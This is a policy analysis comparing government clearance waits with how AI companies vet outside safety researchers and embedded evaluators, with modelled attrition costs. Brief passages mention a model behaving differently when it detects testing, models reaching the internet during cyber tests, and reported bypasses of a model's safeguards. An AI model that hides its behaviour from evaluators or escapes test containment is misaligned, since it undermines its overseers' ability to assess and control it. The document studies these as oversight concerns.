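DCSA uses software called eVetting to apply rules preset by officials and approve cases with no significant problems. Across 34 agencies, it approved more than 102,000 people in 2025 and saved an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 per person. Moderate risk adjudications were averaging 37 days in mid-2025, so the software seems to remove nearly all of the wait at that stage. By June 2026, 39 of a targeted 68 agencies were using it. Complicated cases, including those of many researchers, still go to human adjudicators, who should have more time for them.

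In June 2026, a DCSA official described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). "Months to hours" cannot describe a typical investigation, since the High risk average was still 82 days that quarter, but it may describe individual steps, such as sorting records. A faster step helps only if the time saved is not lost waiting for the next one.

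The main computer system behind the reform, the National Background Investigation Services, is years late. The Defense Department began developing it in 2016, after the theft of OPM's files, and expected to finish in 2019. DCSA paused development in 2024 and now aims to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027. According to GAO, the department spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones through fiscal year 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. At least 46 percent of the milestones that depend on the system have slipped since April 2025.

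The delays have pushed the planned end of the whole reform from 2026 to 2028, but the inventory fell by more than half in 2025 even though the system was unfinished. Better software contributed, especially the change to the application form, as did canceling unnecessary work and receiving fewer requests.

### What officials risk by hurrying

There are good reasons to vet technical experts carefully. Cleared contractors filed more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contact in fiscal year 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). DCSA identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, including AI-enabled software. The most common method, used in 28 percent of incidents, was to approach experts, often with invitations to consult, review papers or speak at conferences.

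These were attempts, and DCSA did not say how many succeeded. Most experts receive such approaches after they have a job, so the figures support training and continuous vetting at least as strongly as they support longer initial investigations. The figures do explain why investigators ask a researcher about foreign colleagues.

The best-known example of speed at the expense of checking is U.S. Investigations Services (USIS), the contractor whose departure preceded the 2014–2018 backlog. In a civil complaint filed in January 2014, the US Justice Department alleged that USIS had sent OPM at least 665,000 investigations as finished without completing the required quality reviews, about 40 percent of the cases it submitted between March 2008 and September 2012. The department said managers did this to increase revenue. Blake Percival, a former USIS manager, had brought the case as a whistleblower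 in 2011, and the 2015 settlement ended it without a finding of liability.

The complaint against USIS concerned missing reviews and does not establish how many files contained a mistake or hid a security risk. But the case shows how a shortcut can cause delay later, since the loss of USIS as a contractor was probably the main cause of the backlog. A decade later, DCSA's team recommended fewer repeated reviews, which meant relaxing the kind of check that USIS had allegedly skipped. If two reviewers look for the same errors, dropping one may do little harm, but DCSA would need error rates to show that.

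Another risk of letting people start early is that the full check never happens. In January 2025 President Trump authorized interim Top Secret clearances with SCI access for White House staff for up to six months. In 2026 MS Now reported that Natalie Harp, one of his closest aides, had worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal vetting process and had declined several times to start it. A former intelligence official discussed the report in a commentary published by Homeland Security Newswire. Harp may have received one of the interim clearances. She submitted her forms after Trump intervened and now has a clearance.

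The commentary accepts interim access because a new administration cannot leave important posts empty for six or seven months. It objects to letting that access continue without the investigation, because officials then do not know what risk they are taking. An automatic expiry date would address that objection if someone enforced it.

Airports have had a similar problem with less sensitive access. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an audit which found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had failed to enforce its screening rules at about 20 airports, and that some workers had kept active badges for months despite disqualifying notices. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* adds that TSA had screened people using inaccurate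 identity information and had left some out of the FBI's continuous monitoring. Airport badges are not security clearances, but both systems depend on someone finishing the check and acting on the result.

### Whether faster checks miss more

No published data show whether faster investigations miss more security risks. The Council's recent reports cover processing times, rejected forms and the number of alerts, but not how often investigators overlook something important, even though GAO had criticized the lack of a quality measure in 2018. DCSA's 2026 strategic plan includes a goal to make its gains in speed permanent and "prove the quality behind them", which suggests the agency thinks it still has to do so.

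The lack of evidence does not favor slow vetting either. Recruits spend much of their wait in a queue, where nobody is checking anything, so shortening the queue should not make an investigation less thorough. Replacing a visit with a telephone call or removing a review might make it less thorough. The 2018 and 2025 reforms included both kinds of change, so their total effect on quality could have been positive or negative.

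Continuous vetting could help measure the quality of background investigations. If a check turns up a conviction from before the person received a clearance, the original investigation probably missed it. DCSA could compare how often this happens after fast and slow investigations. It would have to compare people with similar histories, because complicated cases take longer and also contain more problems to miss. The total number of alerts doesn't measure quality, because it has grown as the government enrolled more people and searched more records. The data would also have to improve, since GAO found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting figures it audited were inaccurate or incomplete.

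Automated checks would miss things that leave no record, such as a concealed relationship with a foreign official. To find these, DCSA could reinvestigate a random sample of recently cleared people, using investigators who had not seen the original findings. If the older methods missed something serious in 2 percent of cases and the faster ones in 4 percent, DCSA would need about 1,100 cases of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. DCSA completes that many initial cases in less than two days, although full reinvestigations would take far more work than the average case. GAO expected to publish two reviews of continuous vetting in the fall of 2026.

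## How long outside researchers now wait for access to AI models

AI companies also check outsiders before giving them access to sensitive systems, but they publish few waiting times. Anyone estimating the wait has to piece it together from application rules, announcement dates and complaints on company forums.

The wait depends on what the researcher wants to do. In most countries, anyone with a payment card can start using a public model within minutes. Researchers need a company's permission for deep model access, meaning anything beyond the public product, such as an unreleased model, a version without its safeguards, or the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they are enough to run a copy of it. Safety researchers ask for this access to learn how a model behaves before its release, or what it could do if its safeguards failed.

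### Research credits

OpenAI's main program for academics offers credits for its publicly available models but no deeper access. Researchers can receive up to $1,000 in credits to spend within a year, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*. Applicants must hold a current post at a university or research organization, or work for a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI checks that the proposal fits its priorities and that the applicant and institution are genuine, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

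OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and issues credits four to six weeks later. A researcher who applies at a random time of year waits about six and a half weeks on average for the next review, so the average total wait is 74 to 88 days, plus however long the review takes. Someone who just misses a review could wait about 19 weeks. Moderate risk vetting averaged 85 days in early 2026, so a graduate student may wait as long for $1,000 of credits as a defense worker waits for a Secret clearance.

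The student can at least start work while she waits if she pays for it herself. But researchers with little money, whom OpenAI says it especially wants to help, are the least able to do that.

In the OpenAI forum thread *Researcher Access Program Application*, one user wrote of researchers "waiting six months" but did not describe a particular case. Under the official schedule, a wait that long would happen only if OpenAI passed over an application in one round and considered it in the next. The thread also quotes an earlier version of the rules, under which payment took up to four weeks; the stated time is now longer. Applicants should not expect news before a review ends. OpenAI does not transfer credits between universities, so a researcher who moves has to apply again, which could easily affect a postdoctoral researcher on a one-year contract.

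Anthropic has a similar program, and researchers apply through an online form. The program does not include fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on new examples. That rules out some safety experiments, such as tests of whether a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

### Permission to use restricted capabilities

OpenAI's models normally refuse some cybersecurity requests, because methods for finding software weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI lets approved users do more through a program called Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber. The first tier, Daybreak Blue, covers defensive work. The Stack reported that members of the second tier, Daybreak Red, can also use models trained specifically to find weaknesses and test whether attacks work.

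Each level of access requires its own approval. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak*, Blue members face the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's most capable models. They need Red approval for looser safeguards, and Red members need another approval for GPT-6 Cyber. A researcher who wants to measure the most dangerous capabilities may therefore have to wait for several decisions in turn.

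Individuals must have a paid plan and a physical security key, and must prove their identity. Biometric Update reported that the identity check involves a government ID and "know your customer" checks like those banks run on new account holders. Organizations describe their security work and how they want to use the models. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which probably favors established firms over researchers working alone.

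OpenAI gives specific times for the automatic steps. A settings change can take up to 15 minutes to work, and recovering a locked account involves a 48-hour wait. For the access decision, it says only that timing "depends on the broader review and provisioning process".

An applicant who fails may get another attempt, but support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. Members who turn off the required security settings lose their access and must verify their identity again. OpenAI has admitted that it removed access from some Blue members after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

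Three threads on OpenAI's forum describe what this is like for applicants:

- In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company passed the ID check, which an outside firm called Persona runs, and was still refused. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had verified the same person instantly for its own program for security professionals, known as CVP.
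- In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had had access since April could not meet the new security rules with a work email address. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, and the program then refused that account.
- Yasser Alenezi, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a certified bug hunter who tests systems with their owners' permission, described an ID check that kept failing and starting again. Another user replied that registration had failed on Windows and Android but worked on an iPhone or iPad.

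These threads can't give a refusal rate, because people approved in a few minutes have little reason to post. They do show that some of the people the program is meant for have failed its vetting, apparently for technical reasons. The waits are also hard to measure, because a person OpenAI refuses without explanation doesn't know whether to try again tomorrow or give up.

Biology researchers have fewer ways to get access. OpenAI offers looser safeguards for life science to select institutions that already have a service agreement with it, and these institutions request an application from their account representative. A biosecurity researcher without such an agreement has no representative to ask, so she would not appear in any count of applications or refusals, much like the engineers whom defense employers pass over because they have no clearance.

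Legal terms can add to the wait for organizations. A customer that joins Trusted Access for Cyber must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over misuse of the access, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. A university's lawyers might take weeks to accept the clause, or might reject it.

Anthropic restricts its strongest cyber model, Mythos, more tightly than OpenAI restricts Daybreak, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic instantly verified one researcher who had joined a program for security professionals, but that case is weak evidence of how long anyone waits for Mythos.

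### Embedded evaluators

A few outside researchers now work inside AI companies. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's new commitment to give independent evaluators "employee-level" access. Evaluators with this access would see how a company trains, tests and uses its models, which they can't learn by testing a finished product.

In September Anthropic announced work with the consulting firm Accenture, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. On October 15, 33 days after Altman's promise, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November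 16, 65 days after the promise.

Most of that time probably went on negotiating terms rather than checking people. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published in October, Reuters cited its earlier report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described outside auditors bargaining with the company over small improvements in access, and could not see why this was necessary after Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement and argues that OpenAI has not met its commitment.

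The two companies' terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI approves in advance which employees the team can talk to, and the team cannot see internal Slack messages |
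| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

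A new organization will probably wait longer than METR did. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and Apollo had run joint studies with OpenAI. METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest, which limits evaluators to narrow investigations and requires approval to publish. SecureBio published a pilot review before its current work on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Evaluators earn trust over successive projects, so the wait for deep access could easily be a year, although no single decision takes nearly that long.

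Evaluators' employers do some of the personnel checks. METR (2026) runs background and reference checks on people it hires, then trains them one to one with mock questions from someone trying to extract secrets. Only staff who work on a model's evaluation can see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename even among themselves. METR does not say how long the background checks take, but they happen during hiring, so they don't delay existing staff when a new project starts.

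The companies' requirements also have a different purpose from a security clearance, which is meant to screen out people who might betray a secret. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise in testing advanced models and should not own shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. These rules protect the public from evaluators who are too close to the company. They may also shrink a small pool of candidates, since many of the people who best understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them and may still own shares.

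Some people doubt that the companies apply their own standard evenly. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two firms already run a joint business group.

### How long testers get with a model

Outside testers can lose time both before and after they get access. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups days to evaluate new models, down from several months. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside teams often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release.

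OpenAI describes a more generous practice. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, it said that outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, had received early versions of its o3 model as well as near-final ones. The US and UK government AI institutes also had early access. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. The two accounts are compatible, because a team can receive an unfinished model and still have only a few days to study it.

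Apollo gives three reasons why more days with the final version would not be enough. A model could do serious damage during internal use at the company, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't see if they have access only to the model. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Embedded work is supposed to address all three problems, so an assessment's length matters less than when it starts and what it covers.

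The new assessments are much longer than a few days. Apollo's six people will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI. Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests, and both organizations intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), which is a narrower scope than it proposed. In mid-November, METR and OpenAI had still not agreed on the scope of a further assessment.

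The public then waits for the findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay for software flaws. It would be harder to justify for a finding about how a company makes decisions, because outsiders can't exploit that finding the way they can exploit a software flaw.

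### The case for wider access and the case for stricter checks

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss problems. They wanted auditors to be able to inspect the model's internal workings, fine-tune it, and see documents about how the company built it. Bucknall and Trager proposed in 2023 that companies provide some of this access through a controlled interface, so that outsiders can run deeper experiments without receiving a copy of the model.

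Longpre and colleagues focus on researchers whom no company has invited. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), they asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. In 2025, they argued that testing inside companies is not enough and that outsiders need a standard way to report flaws. OpenAI offers some of the protection they asked for by letting a safety researcher appeal if she thinks the company suspended her account by mistake. However, she remains bound by its usage policies and may lose access in the meantime. Under a safe harbor, she would know before she started that the company would not suspend her for good-faith testing.

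People who want stricter checks worry most about theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommended that companies give fewer people access to the weights and set up programs to catch insiders who might steal them. A company can't recall a stolen copy of a model, though it can cancel an account within minutes. Embedded evaluators also learn about training methods and unreleased products, which a rival would pay for. The concern with restricted cyber models is misuse. OpenAI says on its Japanese-language application page, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that identity checks and questions about intended use should greatly reduce the risk, though it does not expect them to prevent every abuse.

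Outside testing can go wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cyber tests run by other organizations. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access so they could find their own tools, and had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks. In another, the testing firm Irregular had meant to keep the models offline.

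Those incidents are a good reason to control how people run tests, but a weak reason to investigate the testers. Background checks on all the Institute's employees would not have changed its internet settings. Vetting helps against people who intend to steal or leak, or whom a foreign government could pressure. Isolated computers, monitoring and a second person to review the setup are more useful against accidents.

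The two sides conflict less than their slogans suggest. Researchers could do most of what Casper and colleagues want on the company's own computers, where the weights are hard to copy, and RAND is mainly concerned about people who could copy them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR works roughly this way, since the evaluators use company hardware and never see the model's architecture. The hardest cases are researchers who need to run a model without safeguards on their own equipment and those who need to see nearly everything a company does. Vetting matters more for these researchers, and slow vetting would do more damage because there are so few of them.

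### How this differs from a clearance

Company screening is mostly lighter than a government clearance, and applicants know less about how it works:

| | US Top Secret clearance | Individual Daybreak access | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government adjudicator, using national guidelines | OpenAI | The AI company chooses the organization |
| Main checks | Records and interviews covering foreign ties, money and drug use | Government ID, account security and intended use | Expertise and conflicts of interest, plus any checks by the evaluator's employer |
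| Who is excluded | Nearly all non-citizens | People under 18 or in unsupported regions | Organizations the company does not choose |
| Time | 148 days on average for High risk cases in early 2026 | No stated time | From Altman's promise, 33 days for METR at Anthropic and 65 days for OpenAI's four assessors |
| After a refusal | Written reasons and an appeal | Possibly another attempt | Further negotiation or public complaint |

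Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, entitles anyone denied a security clearance to a written explanation, as far as national security allows, and to an appeal. A bug hunter whom OpenAI turns down has neither right, but loses much less than an engineer whose career depends on a clearance.

The companies also have no equivalent of reciprocity. The security researcher whom Anthropic accepted and OpenAI refused had to prove the same identity to both. If each large developer adds its own checks, an evaluator who wants to compare several companies' models will have to wait for the slowest approval before starting.

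In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that staff who work on the most powerful AI will need intensive vetting, security clearances and constant monitoring. He was writing about the laboratories' own employees, but if the same rule applied to embedded evaluators, the US citizenship requirement for clearances would exclude many of them, however fast the checks were.

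A nonprofit such as METR would also need a sponsor before its staff could be cleared. If the sponsor were the AI company under review, METR would depend on that company for both its staff's clearances and access to the models.

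## A worked estimate of what vetting delays would cost AI safety research

If AI companies put outside safety researchers through clearance-style vetting before giving them deep model access, some would drop out. Nobody has measured how many, so this estimate has to assume dropout rates. The results below are most useful where they hold across a wide range of assumptions.

### How many candidates remain

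Suppose a share h of the remaining candidates leaves each month. After t months, the share still waiting is:

share remaining = exp(−h × t)

Here exp is the exponential function. If h is 5 percent, about 951 of 1,000 candidates remain after one month and 905 after two. The monthly loss shrinks slightly because fewer candidates are left.

Three waits from the US clearance system give a realistic range for t. The Performance Accountability Council's High risk averages are 24 days for a preliminary determination and 148 days for the whole process, and the circulating figure for contractors' Top Secret cases is 243 days.

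| Wait | Remaining if 5% leave each month (assumed) | Remaining if 10% leave each month (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 days | 96% | 92% |
| 148 days | 78% | 61% |
| 243 days | 67% | 45% |

The share of researchers who stay depends only on the product of h and t, so halving the leaving rate keeps as many people as halving the wait. A company that can't speed up its checks could pay researchers while they wait, or give them useful work on public models. If that cut the leaving rate from 5 to 2.5 percent a month, 89 percent would remain after 148 days instead of 78 percent.

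Even a low average rate of withdrawal can leave a small team incomplete. If candidates withdraw at a rate of 5 percent a month and decide independently, the chance that all six members of an evaluation team are still available is about 79 percent after 24 days and about 23 percent after 148 days.

### Who leaves first

Researchers with the best outside offers probably leave fastest. Suppose a fifth of candidates have strong offers and leave at 15 percent a month, while the rest leave at 3 percent.

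| Wait | Everyone still waiting | Sought-after researchers still waiting | Their share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 24 days | 96% | 89% | 19% |
| 148 days | 79% | 48% | 12% |
| 243 days | 69% | 30% | 9% |

The total number remaining is almost the same as in the earlier calculation with a uniform 5 percent rate. A company that tracked only the total would see that 79 percent of candidates remained after 148 days, but not that it had lost more than half of its strongest ones. If we also assume that each sought-after researcher produces three times as much as each of the others, only 70 percent of the group's potential research remains.

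A long wait may also raise the share of dangerous applicants. Someone sent by a foreign intelligence service to steal a model has good reason to be patient. If one applicant in 1,000 is dangerous and never gives up, while 5 percent of the others leave each month, the dangerous share rises to about one in 785 after 148 days, even though the number of dangerous applicants stays the same.

### Work that goes out of date

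Researchers who stay may find that the model they wanted to study is no longer the most capable one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many test results into a single measure of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that between February 2024 and about June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A wait of 148 days is about three times that median, and longer than any model had led since GPT-4.

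New models come out more often than the lead changes. In *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the leaders of the Atlantic Council's AI commission say that leading laboratories released about eighteen frontier models during the commission's eight months of work, or roughly one every two weeks. They don't define "frontier model", so the count is looser than Epoch AI's.

| During a wait of | 24 days | 148 days | 243 days |
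|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, at the commission's pace | about 2 | about 11 | about 18 |
| Rise in the best index score, at 14 points a year | 0.9 points | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Chance that the leading model still leads | 62% | 5% | under 1% |

The 14 points a year is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since September 2024. For scale, about 8 points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which came out eight months later. The last row assumes that the leader changes at random, at the average rate of 17 times in 28 months.

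A model is still useful to researchers after a better one appears, because millions of people may go on using it and its flaws may recur in its successors. How much a delay sets research back depends on the kind of work.

Some safety research loses most of its value within weeks or months, such as testing whether an unreleased model can help attackers, searching for ways around one model's safeguards, or reviewing a training run while the company can still change it. If a company plans to release a model in three weeks, a researcher whose vetting takes 24 days will miss the release decision.

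Other work keeps its value much longer. Methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, tests that apply to many models, and studies of how a company handles warnings should still be useful after a change of leader, so a delay postpones this research without making it obsolete.

The next table shows the combined effect of candidates leaving and work going out of date. We assume that 5 percent of candidates leave each month and that the value of work has one of two half-lives.

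| Wait | Work that keeps its value | Work that loses half its value every six months | Work that loses half its value every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 days | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| 148 days | 78% | 45% | 10% |
| 243 days | 67% | 27% | 2% |

The seven-week column is probably too pessimistic for most projects, since it treats a typical change of leader as halving a project's value. It is more relevant to urgent testing, where a 148-day wait would leave only 12 percent of the value even if nobody gave up, so persuading researchers to wait would save very little.

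Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit how long special access is worth having. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. A researcher who applies on the day a closed model comes out and waits 148 days would typically get access about a month after she could have downloaded a model of similar overall ability. She would still need the company's permission to study how it trained its model or how its monitoring works.

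### One check per project or one check in advance

Losses from vetting also depend on how often researchers go through it. At an attrition rate of 5 percent a month, a group that had to pass a new 148-day check for each of three projects would shrink to 78 percent of its original size after the first check, 61 percent after the second and 48 percent after the third. A single check covering all three projects would leave 78 percent.

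Repeated checks also take up working time. Transluce's current study of OpenAI's alignment tests is due to last six weeks, so a 24-day check before each project of that length would lengthen it by more than half. The table assumes that a researcher does six-week projects back to back and can't do other work while waiting.

| Vetting arrangement | Projects in the first year | Projects in the second year |
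|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 24 days before each project | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 148 days before each project | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 148 days once, before the first project | 5.2 | 8.7 |

A single long check delays research slightly more than repeated short ones in the first year and much less in the second. If the researcher applies while she is busy with other work, she loses almost no time to the wait. Short checks can overlap with other work too, but only if she knows her next project at least 24 days ahead, which is hard when companies release a model every two weeks.

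This is the main argument for vetting people before there is a particular model for them to study. The Institute for Law & AI considers a pre-vetted reserve corps the only one of its six proposals that might meet the government's emergency needs by itself. Its reasoning applies even more to pre-release testing, where the useful period may be a few weeks.

Vetting researchers in advance would mean checking some people who never get a project, and a researcher's circumstances can change between the check and the work. A company could reduce that risk by repeating a few quick checks before each project, without restarting the whole process.

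### Exclusion by nationality

US security clearances are normally open only to citizens, and a vetting scheme for AI researchers that copied this rule would exclude many of the people the field needs. Researchers have measured the share of foreigners in the field in several ways.

| Source | People counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2025 | AI-related PhD graduates in the US | Nearly half are not US citizens |
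| Brookings | Computer science doctorates from US universities, 2021 | 59% went to temporary visa holders |
| Fry and Glennon | 1,757 AI PhD graduates of top US programs | Over half have a first degree from abroad |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | Authors at US institutions, 2019 conference | 31% have a US first degree, 27% a Chinese one |
| The Economist | Authors at US institutions, 2025 conference | About 35% have a US first degree, about 35% a Chinese one |

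The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) is the best guide because it counts citizenship directly. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counts only people on temporary visas, so permanent residents who are not citizens would add to its 59 percent. But its figure covers all of computer science, and much has changed since 2021.

The other three use the place of a person's first degree as a proxy for origin. This is imperfect because some people who studied in Beijing or Delhi have become Americans, and some foreigners did their first degree in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found that 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. Some of the 87 have probably become citizens.

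Conference authors may also differ from company researchers. The Economist warns that Chinese researchers may have stronger reasons to present at NeurIPS, the large AI conference it studied, while leading American laboratories publish less. It found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, though that list included marketing and design staff. However, Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, found that immigrant graduates were more likely than others to take jobs at top AI companies. None of these sources counts safety researchers separately.

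If 45 percent of candidates are not citizens (an assumption based on the White House figure), a citizens-only rule removes 45 percent of all candidates on the first day. A 148-day wait removes 22 percent if 5 percent of the remaining candidates leave each month.

| Policy (5% leave each month, 45% are not citizens) | Candidates remaining |
|---|---|
| Citizens only, 148-day wait | 43% |
| Citizens only, 24-day wait | 53% |
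| Open to all, 148-day wait | 78% |
| Open to all, 24-day wait | 96% |

Dropping the citizenship rule would therefore help much more than cutting the wait from 148 days to 24. On these assumptions, it would help more as long as non-citizens make up more than about 18 percent of candidates, or about 33 percent if 10 percent of candidates leave each month. Cutting the wait would help more only in the worst case, a 243-day wait with 10 percent leaving each month. Cutting that wait to 24 days would keep 51 percent of candidates, while opening the scheme to everyone would keep 45 percent.

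Vetting non-citizens more slowly would also lose far fewer candidates than banning them. If non-citizens waited 243 days and citizens 148, about 73 percent of all candidates would remain.

The US government has already applied such a ban to AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

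The order would have shut out some of the people who had just tested the models. Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Most of the institute's staff are presumably not Americans.

Two weeks later, the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 it ended the controls (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026), and Anthropic restored access worldwide (Fortune, 2026). The ban on Fable 5 had lasted 18 days, more than a third of the time a typical leading model keeps its lead.

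The exemption is a better precedent for safety research than the ban, because it let foreigners in based on the organization they worked for. It would not have helped an independent researcher or an unlisted nonprofit. The legal position is also unsettled. Mayer Brown notes that the department had previously advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and a customer with employees in Canada has sued.

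### When a check is worth its cost

All these losses could be worth accepting if vetting prevents enough harm. The Performance Accountability Council likewise describes the government's task as balancing lower risk against delay and cost.

A check prevents more than it costs when:

q × s × H > L × V

- q is the chance that a candidate would misuse the access if nobody checked.
- s is the share of such people the check catches.
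- H is the harm that one of them would do, beyond what they could do without the access.
- L is the share of research lost because of the check.
- V is the value of one candidate's research, including any harm it would prevent.

The harm from one misuse (H) and the value of one researcher's project (V) must be in the same unit. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous and vetting catches half of the dangerous candidates. A 148-day wait that loses 22 percent of the research is then worthwhile only if one misuse would do more harm than about 430 researchers' projects would do good. For a 24-day wait, the threshold is about 77 projects.

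The same condition gives the longest wait worth imposing for each kind of access. The harm figures below are invented, and the calculation again assumes that 5 percent of candidates leave each month.

| Access | Assumed harm from one misuse, in research projects | Longest worthwhile wait, lasting work | Longest worthwhile wait, work that loses half its value every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 10 | 3 days | Less than a day |
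| Weights of an ordinary closed model | 200 | 64 days | 7 days |
| Hazardous capabilities without safeguards | 500 | 175 days | 18 days |

The order of the rows is easier to defend than the numbers. Refusing a researcher a public model prevents very little misuse. A company can't recall stolen weights, but they lose some of their advantage once open-weight models catch up. Access to a model that will help design a cyberattack or a biological weapon could lead to harm that no later release would undo. Access to the weights of a hazardous model carries both risks and would justify the strictest checks.

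The table's results depend heavily on how many candidates are dangerous. For hazardous capabilities and lasting work, the longest worthwhile wait falls from 175 days to 15 if one candidate in 10,000 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. If one in 100 is dangerous, the harm prevented exceeds the whole value of the research, so any wait is worthwhile. People who disagree about vetting safety researchers may mostly be disagreeing about this proportion, and there is hardly any evidence on it.

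The dispute over Fable 5 depended on H instead. According to public reports that Mayer Brown cites, the government acted after hearing that researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and use it to find unknown software flaws and write attack code. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, access to Fable 5 added little to what an attacker could already do, and hardly any restriction would have passed the test. The government made few details public, so outsiders can't settle the question.

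The condition also helps choose between a quick check and a thorough one. Suppose a 24-day check catches half of dangerous candidates and a 148-day check catches 70 percent. Both shares are assumptions. The extra 124 days catch another 20 percent of dangerous candidates but lose another 18 percent of the research. The extra time is worthwhile only if one misuse does more harm than about 890 projects do good, a threshold more than ten times as high as the quick check's. A company could reasonably use the quick check for most researchers and reserve the long one for the few who need hazardous capabilities on their own equipment.

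A background check prevents less additional harm where monitoring and the use of company computers already work well, so a long wait is hardest to justify there.

### Where the comparison with government clearances fails

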